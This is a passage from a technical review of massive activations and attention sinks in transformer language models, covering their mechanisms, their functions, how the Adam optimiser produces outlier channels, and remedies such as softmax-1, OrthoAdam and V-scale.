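For the first position, the effective signal has very large values in a few channels. To check whether it also describes real tokens, the feed-forward output was computed for each token with and without its position vector. At the first position, the difference between the two outputs had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the effective signal. With the first layer's attention and normalisation included, the similarity was 0.76, so the simple formula only approximates the whole layer.

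They then intervened on 300 inputs of 40 tokens each, taken from film reviews, mathematics problems and program code. They measured the average share of attention from tokens in the second half of an input to the first position in layers 4 to 11. Without intervention, it was 56.3%.

- When they gave the first token the position vector of the second, it fell to 1.7%.
- When they set the first token's embedding to zero but kept its position vector, it stayed at 56.1%.
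- When they skipped all feed-forward blocks, it fell to 28.3%.
- When they swapped the effective signals of the first two positions after the first layer, it fell to 3.5%, but swapping only the raw position vectors at the same point left it at 55.7%.

These interventions measured attention, not the size of the spike, but they show that GPT-2 relies on the position vector to identify the first token, and that which token it is makes almost no difference. Later layers use the version of the position vector that the feed-forward block has processed.

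The largest activation in this model is in channel 447 and reaches about 3,000 on the first token. Most of the increase comes from the third layer's feed-forward block. The first layer therefore seems to prepare the position signal, and the third layer amplifies it. Only a few hidden units in the third layer are strongly active on the first token, and their output weights into channel 447 are unusually large. The block's output bias, a constant added at every position, also raises the channel's value.

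The same weights process every token, so they raise channel 447 on ordinary tokens too, though far less. GPT-2's feed-forward blocks do not multiply a hidden unit's output by a second factor, so for large inputs the output grows in proportion to the input rather than with its square. Producing an extreme activation therefore requires large weights.

The Llama models have no position vectors, and other models with attention sinks lack other parts of GPT-2's mechanism. Ran-Milo and colleagues therefore conclude that attention sinks can arise in several ways. The spikes probably can too, at least in how the model identifies the first token.

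### When a repeated word looks like a first token

Some language models eventually start to produce unrelated text when a user asks them to repeat a single word many times. Yona and colleagues trace this error to the way Llama-type models detect the first token.

At the end of a long run of the word "poem", almost every token a head can attend to is another "poem". Rotary embeddings change queries and keys but not values, so in the first layer all these copies have the same value vector, and any weighted average of them is that same vector. The head also outputs this vector for a single "poem" with nothing before it, so the detector for one-token sequences also responds to a long run of identical tokens.

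Any text before the run makes a difference, but less and less as the run grows. Suppose there are k earlier tokens and n copies of the repeated word, and attention scores can differ by at most c. The earlier tokens can then receive at most the share

k / (k + n e⁻ᶜ)

With four earlier tokens and c = 3, this limit is 98.8% for one copy of the word, 7.4% for 1,000 copies and 2.0% for 4,000. Yona and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the last token's vector converges to the vector for the same word on its own, and that this holds for the whole network. They also compared the first attention layer's output for single words such as "cat" and "the" with its output for up to 500 repetitions of the same word after a short introduction. The difference shrank as the number of repetitions increased.

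The repeated tokens then activate the same hidden units as a true first token and acquire vectors of similar length. Setting these units to zero shortened the vectors of both BOS and the repeated tokens, which shows that their extreme values have the same source. In the middle layers, the repeated tokens receive about as much attention as a normal first token. The effect required about 450 repetitions in LLaMA-1-7B, 1,000 in LLaMA2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B-Instruct and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

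In LLaMA2-7B, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" didn't create attention sinks, although the theorem applies to every token. These words may need more repetitions than the researchers tried, or they may be among the few vocabulary entries that don't spike even in first position. One could check the second explanation directly. The details of the first attention layer were specific to LLaMA2, so the mechanism that makes repeated words resemble first tokens may differ somewhat in other models.

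The theorem covers position encodings that act only on queries and keys. In GPT-2, each copy of a repeated word has a different position vector and therefore a different value vector, so a long run of copies doesn't become identical to a single token in this way. If this explanation of the error is right, GPT-2 should be much less prone to it.

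## What does the model use these activations for?

LLaMA2-7B depends heavily on its massive activations, although their exact values reflect almost nothing about the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues showed this by changing only these activations, and only at the layer where they first appear. In one test they set them to zero, and in another they set each to its average over 100 passages.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
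|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

(Perplexity is for Wikipedia text. Accuracy is the mean over five multiple-choice tests, on which random guessing would score about 40%.)

Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no damage. The researchers therefore compare massive activations to a bias, the constant b in a layer that computes y = Wx + b. The model depends on the value being large, but not on the small differences in that value between texts.

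Setting the values to their average is a fairly mild test, because they vary little between passages and normalisation would hide most of the difference. A stricter test used versions of the vision transformer DINOv2 that have four registers, extra tokens that do not correspond to any part of the image. In the largest version, one register has all the massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the whole vector of every register, at every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. Accuracy stayed at 87.0% in the largest version and changed by at most 0.2 points in three smaller ones. The registers therefore also act as constants, at least for recognising what is in an image.

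### Models that lose little

Owen and colleagues repeated both tests on the 17 models in which they had found massive activations with BOS. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
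| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Phi-2 | 64.40 | 64.30 |

Setting these activations to their average values made practically no difference in any of the 17 models, so the finding that they behave like constants is well supported. How much a model depends on them varies widely. Without them, six models collapse, three become much worse, and in the other eight perplexity rises by about 11% at most. A model that gave every vocabulary entry the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size. Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B end up far worse than that, so they must be assigning high probability to the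 wrong tokens.

Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would be damaged, though they noticed that the damage tends to be worse where the values appear abruptly, stay constant through the middle layers and disappear abruptly at the end. One possible reason is that the intervention zeroed the values only where they first appeared. In Falcon-2-11B, later blocks add more to the massive activations in several steps, and in OPT and Phi-2 the values build up gradually over many layers, so these models may rebuild what was removed. This can't be the full explanation, because the values also keep rising with depth in Gemma-3-4B, which the intervention damages badly. Zeroing the values after every layer would show which of the eight models can work without them.

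### How a spike becomes an attention sink

Attention blocks receive the residual stream only after normalisation, which turns a spike token's activations into a vector with a few large entries and the rest close to zero. The vector in the earlier example had one entry of 100, and its other 999 entries were each 1 or −1. The table shows how RMS normalisation changes that vector as the large entry grows.

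| Large entry | Large entry after normalisation | Size of every other entry after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 30.2 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 31.6 | 0.0032 |

When several channels spike, their normalised values also depend on the ratios between them, which hardly change from token to token. The four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B have magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. Their signs and ratios suggest that the first two are on one spike token and the last two on the other. If so, normalisation changes the first pair to about 55.1 and 32.5 and the second to about 55.0 and 32.7, making the two tokens nearly identical even though one had values more than three times as large.

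An attention head multiplies this vector by its key weights. Because almost every entry is close to zero, the key of a spike token is approximately

key ≈ 55 × (weights for one spiking channel) − 33 × (weights for the other)

The weights are fixed after training, so this key is nearly the same in every text, and the head can learn during training to produce queries that match it whatever the rest of the text contains. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared queries and keys in heads with and without attention sinks. In a typical sink head, ordinary tokens' queries were closer to the spike tokens' keys than to other ordinary tokens' keys, while in a typical head without a sink they were about equally close to both.

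In LLaMA2-7B, the spike appears in layer 2 and attention concentrates on the spike tokens from layer 3 onwards. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that, from that layer on, many of the attention scores between ordinary tokens are negative, while the scores for spike tokens are slightly positive. Softmax turns such a gap into a very uneven distribution. A spike token competing with 1,000 ordinary tokens receives 52% of the attention if they all score 7 points lower, and 89% if they all score 9 points lower.

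*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the third layer of LLaMA2-7B, the queries and keys of spike tokens line up in coordinates 58 and 122 of the head's 128. In the usual implementation of rotary embeddings, these two coordinates form a pair that rotates by only about 14 degrees over 1,000 tokens. This would help tokens far into the text match the key almost as well as tokens near the beginning.

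A head also needs enough coordinates to keep the spike tokens' keys apart from the other keys. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models with different head sizes. With 128 coordinates per head, 46.0% of the heads had an attention sink, but with 8 coordinates only 4.1% did. Models with smaller heads also predicted text less well. Using 512 heads of size 8 instead of 32 heads of size 128 kept the total number of coordinates the same, but still only 11.0% of the heads had a sink.

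### How a head can do nothing

Attending to a token normally means copying information from it. But An and colleagues found that the value vectors of spike tokens are small in most heads and layers, so these tokens contribute little even when they receive most of the attention. If p is the share that goes to the sink, the head's output is

output = (1 − p) × (average value of the other tokens) + p × (value of the sink)

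When a sink receives a share p of a head's attention and its value is close to zero, the head adds only about 1 − p of what it would otherwise have added. A sink that receives 90% of the attention cuts the head's contribution to about a tenth. Attention shares must add up to one, but when the text contains nothing useful to a head, its attention can go to a token that hardly affects the output.

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma-7B that works this way. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to BOS. Among the value vectors they compared, the one for BOS was the shortest and the one for the apostrophe the longest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere. Because the head is in the first layer, it attends to BOS before any feed-forward block could have produced a massive activation.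 It must identify BOS by its embedding, so even this clear example of a head doing nothing does not depend on a massive activation.

In GPT-2 medium, some individual feed-forward neurons help switch attention heads off by directing their attention to BOS. Attending to BOS has little effect in this model, because in the median head the output BOS contributes is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. These neurons write a vector into the residual stream that turns a later head's query towards the key of BOS. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the head's query weights and the key of BOS gives a score for this effect. A positive score means activating the neuron should increase attention to BOS and shrink the head's output.

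Neuron 3594 in layer 4 scores highly for one head in layer 5. Deleting the neuron's positive activation only from that head's input reduces the head's attention to BOS and increases the norm of its output. Several other pairs of neurons and heads behave similarly, while some neurons switch a head on instead. The neurons' activations depend on the text, so the model can switch a head on for some tokens and off for others. This is good evidence that the trained model uses attention sinks to switch heads on and off, at least in GPT-2 medium.

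### A fixed bias or an adjustable scale?

Sun, Chen and colleagues interpret the sink differently. In LLaMA2-7B, they split each token's attention output into the part from the spike tokens and the part from all other tokens. The spike tokens contributed nearly the same vector to every token in a text, and this vector was very similar across texts. They concluded that the model uses massive activations to add a constant bias to the attention output. They also trained a GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in every head. It did not develop massive activations, which they took as further support.

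But an extra key and value add a vector and also take attention away from the real tokens. An and colleagues separated these effects by training five small GPT-2 models. In the formulas below, A is the ordinary attention output, v′ is a learned vector, and p and s are numbers that depend on the context and vary between tokens and heads.

| Attention output | What the change provides | Massive activations develop? |
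|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | yes |
| A + v′ | a fixed bias | yes |
| A + p v′ | a bias that depends on context | yes |
| (1 − p) A + p v′ | the same kind of bias, plus scaling | no |
| s A | scaling only | no |

The third and fourth models are the most informative pair because they differ only in the factor 1 − p, and only the model with that factor avoids massive activations. The last model has no added bias and also avoids them. Scaling is therefore a more convincing explanation than a bias, though each result comes from one small model of a type that loses little performance when its massive activations are zeroed.

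Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same contrast in models with seven billion parameters. When they multiplied each head's output by a gate computed from the current token's vector, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to 6.4% and the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 186. With a learned gate that did not depend on the context, 41.3% of heads still had a sink and the largest activation was 1,884. When all heads shared one context-dependent gate, 31.2% of heads still had a sink, which suggests that different heads need to be switched off at different times.

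The two interpretations can be reconciled, because a constant in the residual stream can support scaling that changes with the text. A spike token's key and value are nearly constant, which is why fixing the massive activations at their average does no harm. The other tokens' queries still vary, and so does the share of their attention that goes to the sink. An and colleagues report that this share ranges from about 20% to 95% across heads and tokens.

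### Limiting how information spreads

Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks, which leave many heads doing little, help the model by preventing over-mixing. Each attention layer averages information from several tokens, so after many layers the tokens' vectors could become too similar to be useful.

The researchers derive an upper limit on how much a small change to one token can affect the final vector of another. The change can travel along many paths, moving to another token or staying where it is at each layer. To calculate the limit, they multiply the attention shares along each path and add up the results, with an allowance for the residual connection. If every head gives 90% of its attention to the first token, at most 10% is left for each step between ordinary tokens, and a path with three such steps has a weight of at most 0.001 per combination of heads. The first token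 can't pass the change on, because it never receives information from later tokens. This calculation treats the attention shares as fixed, although a change to the text would alter them too.

Researchers tested the idea by changing a single word in a prompt to Gemma-7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and following the effect through the layers. The change spread much more widely without the BOS token than with it. However, Gemma-7B behaves like the models trained with BOS always in first position, which fail badly without it, so the wider spread could be one symptom of a general breakdown.

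If the argument is right, larger models should also have more sinks, because deeper networks mix information more often. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that give BOS at least 80% of their attention is 46.0% in the model with 8 billion parameters (32 layers), 73.5% at 70 billion (80 layers) and 78.3% at 405 billion (126 layers). The trend fits the prediction, but larger models also have many more heads, so they may just have more that are useless for any given token.

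The evidence on text length is contradictory. Longer texts offer more tokens to mix, so Barbero and colleagues expected training on longer texts to produce more sinks. Their models with about 120 million parameters had almost none after training on windows of 128 tokens and many after training on longer windows. In the much larger models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the maximum length hardly mattered. The share of heads with a sink was 42.1% for texts of up to 256 tokens and 46.0% for texts of up to 4,096. Whether training included short contexts did matter. When training counted only the predictions from position 1,024 onwards, the share fell to 13.0%, with no loss in text prediction. If sinks mainly protected against over-mixing in long texts, they should have been at least as useful to this model.

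Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose that sinks instead help heads to concentrate on nearby tokens. They observed that, apart from the sink, sink heads mostly attend to tokens close to the current one. But a sink reduces the attention to near and distant tokens in the same proportion, so it can't by itself make a head favour nearby ones. It could still stop such a head from averaging over thousands of distant tokens when nothing nearby is relevant. The head would again be doing nothing, so the two explanations may describe much the same behaviour.

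### Rescaling the other channels

Qiu and colleagues extend the idea of scaling from attention to normalisation, and from massive activations to outlier channels. Softmax and RMS normalisation both divide each entry by a quantity computed from all the entries, so one very large attention score or residual stream channel shrinks all the others.

In the example vector, raising the large entry from 100 to 200 lowers the other entries after normalisation from 0.30 to 0.16. A model can therefore turn 999 channels up or down by changing one. The large entry itself may have little influence on the next block, because the gains on outlier channels are often tiny. A gain of 0.006 would reduce the large entry from 30.2 to 0.18, less than any of the others. Qiu and colleagues compare this to the small value vectors of attention sinks. In both cases, the outlier rescales everything else but contributes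 little itself.

An outlier channel can be useful even if it has the same value on every token, because it lets information about the size of the other entries reach the next block. Learned gains could shrink the other channels just as well, but they couldn't preserve this information. Without an outlier, a vector of entries of plus or minus 1 and a vector of entries of plus or minus 2 become identical after normalisation, which keeps only the proportions between entries. With a constant entry of 100, the other entries become plus or minus 0.30 in the first case and plus or minus 0.53 in the second.

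Feed-forward neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2 medium is a small-scale example of this rescaling. Its output weights are unusually large, but they point in a direction that has almost no direct effect on the logits. When the neuron's activation increases, the final normalisation divides the whole residual stream by a larger number, so the logits shrink and the probability spreads more evenly over the vocabulary. The rank of the correct token hardly changes, so the neuron seems to affect the model's confidence more than which token it ranks highest.

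Qiu and colleagues tested their account during training, in models with two billion parameters. Capping the residual stream at 10 or 100 made training fail. With a cap of 1,000, training finished with a slightly higher loss, 1.970 instead of 1.964. These caps also limit massive activations, so the researchers repeated the test in a model with gated attention, which had outlier channels but few attention sinks. This model trained even with a cap of 10, and its loss rose only from 1.957 to 1.960. These results suggest that the scaling inside attention matters most for stable training. The evidence that outlier channels help is much weaker, because a difference of 0.003 could easily be chance variation between training runs.

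They also replaced normalisation with Dynamic Tanh, a function that treats each channel separately and so can't use one channel to rescale another. Training failed at the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The model trained only at the lowest rate they tried, with a loss of 2.216. Sun, Canziani and colleagues made the same replacement in their larger model and performance didn't get worse, with a perplexity of 10.0 instead of 10.1.

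The learning rate could explain the disagreement. The larger model's standard rate was 0.0003, while Qiu and colleagues normally used 0.0043 and had to lower it to 0.0005. Rescaling through normalisation may help a model tolerate large training steps without being necessary for good predictions. Training both kinds of model at the same range of rates would test this. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why rescaling should be needed.

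### Spikes without sinks, and sinks without spikes

Massive activations and attention sinks usually occur on the same tokens, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that they work at different levels. A massive activation acts across the whole model, because the residual stream carries it through the middle layers and every block there receives nearly the same vector for that token. They compare this vector to an extra set of parameters. An attention sink acts within a single head, and other heads in the same layer may attend very little to the same token.

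The two also respond differently to changes in training, as these versions of their seven-billion-parameter model show.

| Version | Largest activation | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| extra normalisation after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of normalisation | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| trained on positions 1,024–4,096 only | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
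| trained on positions 1,024–5,120 only | 42,365 | 8.0% | 10.1 |

The model with Dynamic Tanh has more attention sinks than the standard version, although its largest activation is 25 times smaller. It still uses the first token as its sink, but it must identify that token in some other way. The models trained only on later positions have far fewer sinks than the standard version, although their activations are about ten times larger than the standard version's. A massive activation gives attention heads a convenient constant key, but they don't have to use it, and they can use something else if it is missing.

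The first experiment zeroed the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B after its later layers had adapted to them throughout training. Without them, normalisation no longer shrinks the ordinary values of "Summer" to near zero. The token's key therefore changes, and heads that relied on that key to do nothing probably start to add unwanted information. The collapse shows how much the trained model depends on its massive activations, but a model that never develops large ones can predict text just as well.

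## Why does training produce them, and can they be prevented?

Models can predict text well without massive activations, yet most models develop them. An explanation has to cover both why a large value occupies a single channel, when the architecture gives no channel a special role, and why the vectors of a few tokens become so long. These may have different causes, because a rotation would spread the large value over many channels without shortening the vector.

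### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

Elhage and colleagues investigated what distinguishes individual channels in a 200-million-parameter model. Layer normalisation was one possible cause, but outliers remained when they removed its slight dependence on individual channels. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, later compared several kinds of normalisation and found outliers with every one. The version with the highest kurtosis had no learned gains.

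Another possible cause was rounding. Computers store activations with a limited number of digits, so adding a small number to a very large one loses precision, and a model might do better if it kept its large values in separate channels. To test this, Elhage and colleagues applied random rotations to all the weight matrices of a trained model. The rotations changed the loss, which was about 3.02 beforehand, by less than the usual difference between two training runs.

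They also trained two models with rotations built in. In one, every block applied the same random rotation when it read from the stream and reversed it when it wrote back. In the other, every read and write had its own rotation. Both models learned as well as an ordinary one, and the kurtosis of the stream itself was almost exactly 3. But in the model with the shared rotation, the rotated vectors that the blocks read had outliers as strong as usual. The model with separate rotations had only slight traces of them, mostly in early layers. The outliers therefore line up with the coordinates of the weight matrices, and they become large only when many blocks share those coordinates.

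This suggested that the cause was the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. Most language models use Adam or its variant AdamW, which scale the update to each weight separately, so their updates depend on the choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues identified Adam as the cause only tentatively, because they had not trained a model with a different optimiser.

### How Adam treats channels separately

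For each weight, training computes a gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. Plain gradient descent moves every weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for the gradient and v for its square, and makes the change

change in weight = −η × m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose one weight has a gradient of 0.0001 at every step, while another's alternates between 1 and −1. For the first weight, m and √v are equal, so Adam moves it by the full η each time. For the second, m averages out to nearly zero, so the weight hardly moves. Adam therefore moves a weight as far when its gradient is small and steady as when it is large and steady.

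The squaring also makes Adam sensitive to the choice of coordinates. If two weights have gradients of 1 and 0, Adam's first step has length η. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes 0.71 and 0.71, and Adam moves both weights by η, a step of length 1.41η. Gradient descent would take the same step in either case. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) proves that every rule that applies a fixed nonlinear function to each coordinate of the current gradient is sensitive in this way. The only coordinate changes that don't affect Adam's step are renumbering the coordinates and flipping their signs. This fits the evidence on outliers, which align with single channels but have arbitrary channel numbers and signs.

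Singh also trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by rotations inside their attention heads. The two models in each pair stayed equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step. By the end of training with Adam, the products of their query and key weights differed by 56%. These experiments did not measure outliers in the residual stream.

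Sensitivity to coordinates doesn't explain why a large value concentrates in one channel. In the example with two weights, Adam even takes the longer step when the gradient is spread out. Concentration may instead arise because Adam takes larger steps when a weight's gradient is consistent. If a model benefits from a constant value on the first token, the weights that write this value receive a similar gradient in every text. In a channel that carries little else, Adam would turn this gradient into full-sized steps. If the value were spread over many channels that also carry other information, this gradient would mix with gradients that vary between texts, which would increase √v and shrink the steps. None of these studies tests this explanation directly.

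Two measurements support part of this explanation. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) studied the weights in Pythia that write to channels with large activations. The raw gradient pushed these weights to grow at a relative rate of about 0.0001, far below the 0.01 rate at which weight decay shrinks them, but after Adam's scaling the push exceeded the decay. In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) calculated that one more AdamW step on a trained model with 1.28 billion parameters would enlarge the massive activations at every layer, mostly because of Adam's stored averages rather than the newest gradient.

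### What happens with another optimiser?

The most direct test is to train the same model with different optimizers. In one comparison, a model with 12 million parameters learned to write children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which averages past gradients but does not rescale each weight's update separately. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

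Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found the same contrast in GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. They also designed OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's formula and rotates the resulting step back. All the models in this comparison used a modified softmax, described below, and normalisation with a single gain shared by all channels.

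| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 432.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (scales each weight, no momentum) | 70.5 | 302.2 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |

(The SGD models trained for eight times as long as the others.)

OrthoAdam still adapts its step sizes, so adaptive steps alone do not produce the outliers. They arise when the optimiser adapts its steps in the same coordinates in which the blocks read and write. A study by He and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with SOAP, an optimiser that applies AdamW after rotating the gradients into coordinates it computes during training. In a 125-million-parameter model, SOAP reduced kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. McClendon and colleagues cite a larger experiment from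 2025, in which Park and colleagues replaced Adam and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers.

Smaller changes to Adam also reduce outliers. He et al. found fewer with lower learning rates and with a larger ε. For a weight with a steady gradient of 0.000001, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ cuts Adam's step from 99% of the learning rate to 9%, so small, steady gradients lose most of the advantage Adam gives them. The larger ε kept kurtosis below 10 in a seven-billion-parameter model, but training became much slower.

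### Two remedies for two kinds of outlier

Kaul and colleagues' modified softmax, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator:

share of token i = exp(score of i) / (1 + sum of exp(score) over all tokens)

With softmax-1, a head's attention weights can add up to less than one, so the head can attend to nothing. This is equivalent to adding an imaginary token with a score of zero and a value vector of zeros. Kaul and colleagues tested softmax-1 and OrthoAdam separately and together, and reported results for the first token separately from those for the other tokens.

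| Model (130 million parameters) | Change | Perplexity | Largest value, first token | Largest value, other tokens | First token receives most attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style | none | 22.9 | 7,018 | 1,015 | 52.7% |
| GPT-2 style | softmax-1 | 22.7 | 1,134 | 968 | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 style | OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 4,285 | 433 | 42.4% |
| GPT-2 style | both | 22.8 | 318 | 262 | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 style | none | 17.4 | 4,623 | 1,627 | 10.5% |
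| Llama 2 style | softmax-1 | 17.2 | 1,340 | 1,229 | 1.6% |
| Llama 2 style | OrthoAdam | 17.4 | 4,686 | 1,629 | 10.3% |
| Llama 2 style | both | 17.3 | 161 | 157 | 1.7% |

(The largest values are averages over layers. The last column is the share of cases, counting every head and token, in which the first token receives more attention than any other.)

With softmax-1 alone, the first token's largest value falls almost to the level of the other tokens, so the massive activations practically disappear, but the outlier channels remain. In the GPT-2-style model, OrthoAdam alone more than halves the values on other tokens but leaves a large spike on the first. This supports treating massive activations and outlier channels as separate problems. The evidence from the Llama-style model is less clear, because OrthoAdam alone changes almost nothing there.

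Learned normalisation gains may also align outliers with channels, even when the optimiser doesn't, because they can scale each channel separately. In a further set of GPT-2-style models, those trained with OrthoAdam and softmax-1 had a kurtosis of 3.0 when normalisation had a single gain, but 380.9 when each channel had its own. With OrthoAdam, a single gain and ordinary softmax, kurtosis was still 323.0. Nothing obvious in that set-up favours individual channels, so the alignment of the remaining spike is unexplained.

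### Do massive activations regulate gradients?

An optimiser that favours single channels doesn't explain why the first token's vector becomes so long. The extra length seems to serve little purpose when the model processes text, because normalisation removes most of its effect on the next block's calculation. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, March 2026) proposes that it serves a purpose during training, when gradients travel backwards through the network.

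An attention head's output for token t is a weighted average of value vectors, in which token s has weight a_ts. Going backwards, the gradient follows the same weights in the opposite direction:

gradient at the value of s = sum over t ≥ s of a_ts × g_t

Here g_t is the gradient at the head's output for token t. Suppose each of 2,048 tokens gives half its attention to the first. If all the g_t were identical, the gradient at the first token's value would be about 1,024 times as large as a single g_t. If they were equally large but independent, they would partly cancel, and the total would be about 23 times as large. Chen and colleagues call this accumulation a gradient sink. In their own models and in published Qwen, Llama and GLM models, the first token's gradient at the input to attention was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens.

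Normalisation can reduce this gradient before it reaches earlier layers. Making a vector ten times as long doesn't change its normalised form, so a small change to the longer vector has only a tenth of the effect. The general bound is

gradient before normalisation ≤ (largest gain / RMS(x)) × gradient after normalisation

where both gradients stand for their lengths. (Going backwards, the gradient "after" normalisation comes first.) A massive activation raises RMS(x) and so protects the earlier layers from a large gradient. In the researchers' models, the first token's gradient grew most inside the attention block, and normalisation then shrank it most. The gradient in the residual stream usually changed little overall.

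If this is the reason for massive activations, reducing the gradient in some other way should make them unnecessary. Chen and colleagues tested this with V-scale, which multiplies each value vector v by

r / (r + C), where r is the squared length of v

C is a learned number, initially set to the typical squared length. At that setting, a value vector with a third of the typical length has a squared length r of C/9, so V-scale cuts the vector to a tenth and reduces most of the gradient passing through it by the same factor. Vectors much longer than typical pass almost unchanged. Since sink tokens tend to have short value vectors, V-scale mainly weakens their gradients.

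In a model with 300 million parameters, the typical ratio of the first token's gradient to the other early tokens' gradients fell from 40.3 to 5.6. The attention sinks remained and became slightly stronger in several layers, but the first token's vector was much shorter. The same happened in a model with a billion parameters, and its results on standard tests stayed similar overall.

V-scale also shrinks the value vectors themselves, so the researchers trained a control that changes only the gradients, not the forward calculation. Massive activations shrank there too, which is good evidence that they depend on the gradients that reach the sink token. The result is hard to explain only by what massive activations do when the model processes text.

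The evidence that these spikes exist to regulate gradients at the sink token is weaker. Training also uses the gradient there to set what the early layers write to that token, so weakening it might slow the spike's growth whatever the spike is for. To separate the two effects, one could leave the gradient intact until the spike has formed, then weaken it. If the spike shrank with nothing else changed, the regulation account would be more convincing.

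McClendon and colleagues found support for the link between length and gradient in a model with 51 million parameters. When they removed large channels one at a time, the gradient multiplied by the RMS stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. Removing the largest channel changed the RMS by only about 5%. The gradient therefore depends on the length of the whole vector, and many moderate channels would have the same effect as one extreme channel. The gradient account can explain why the vector is long, but its alignment with single channels needs a separate cause, such as Adam.

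He and colleagues offer another explanation, based on how similar the tokens' vectors become. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the highest kurtosis was also the one where the vectors were most alike, with an average correlation above 0.8. They derive an equation in which greater similarity between tokens must increase either the kurtosis or the correlations between channels, but the equation doesn't determine which. A rotation leaves the similarities between tokens unchanged and brings kurtosis down to about 3, so similarity cannot explain why outliers align with single channels either.

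### Why they stop growing, and why they persist

The gradient bound gives a minimum length for the first token's vector but no maximum. In McClendon and colleagues' experiments, weight decay set the limit. The typical size of the activations fell when they continued training with weight decay and kept rising when they continued without it. The peak of the largest activation was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the decay strength, so quadrupling the decay roughly halved the peak. Sun, Canziani and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter models also had much larger activations without weight decay.

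Which channels grow depends on chance. Three versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in the random seed shared none of their top three channels. In one of them, the eventual top three were already in place by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Their share of the squared length of the first token's activation vector then rose from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end, as other large channels shrank. McClendon and colleagues could not explain why some channels that were large early in training stayed large and others did not.

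Mukhopadhyay and colleagues asked why later layers don't remove a spike sooner, since they could do so at any point. They found that attention and feed-forward blocks give massive channels unusually small weights when reading the residual stream, but not when writing to it, so the blocks can't easily correct those channels. The researchers call this read-blindness, which is a strong term because the blocks still read the channels to some extent. In the 1.28-billion-parameter model, their score of 0.75 for the value weights means that even in the layer that reads massive channels least, the squared weights on those channels are about a third of the average.

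By step 2,300, the feed-forward blocks' reading weights were already distinctively small for the channels that would later become massive, while the strong amplification of those channels was distinctive only at step 4,500. To test whether small reading weights are necessary, the researchers fixed the feed-forward blocks' input weights as random matrices that read all directions equally. The largest activation fell from 2,270 to 681, and perplexity improved from 14.21 to 13.67. When they instead forced the value weights to read all directions equally, the largest activation stayed above 2,000. In each case, the reading weights that could still change were small for the massive channels, so no single set of reading weights is responsible.

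### Comparing attempts at prevention

Several groups have trained models with smaller outliers or almost none. The table gives values for comparable models without and with each change, and a dash means no figure is available.

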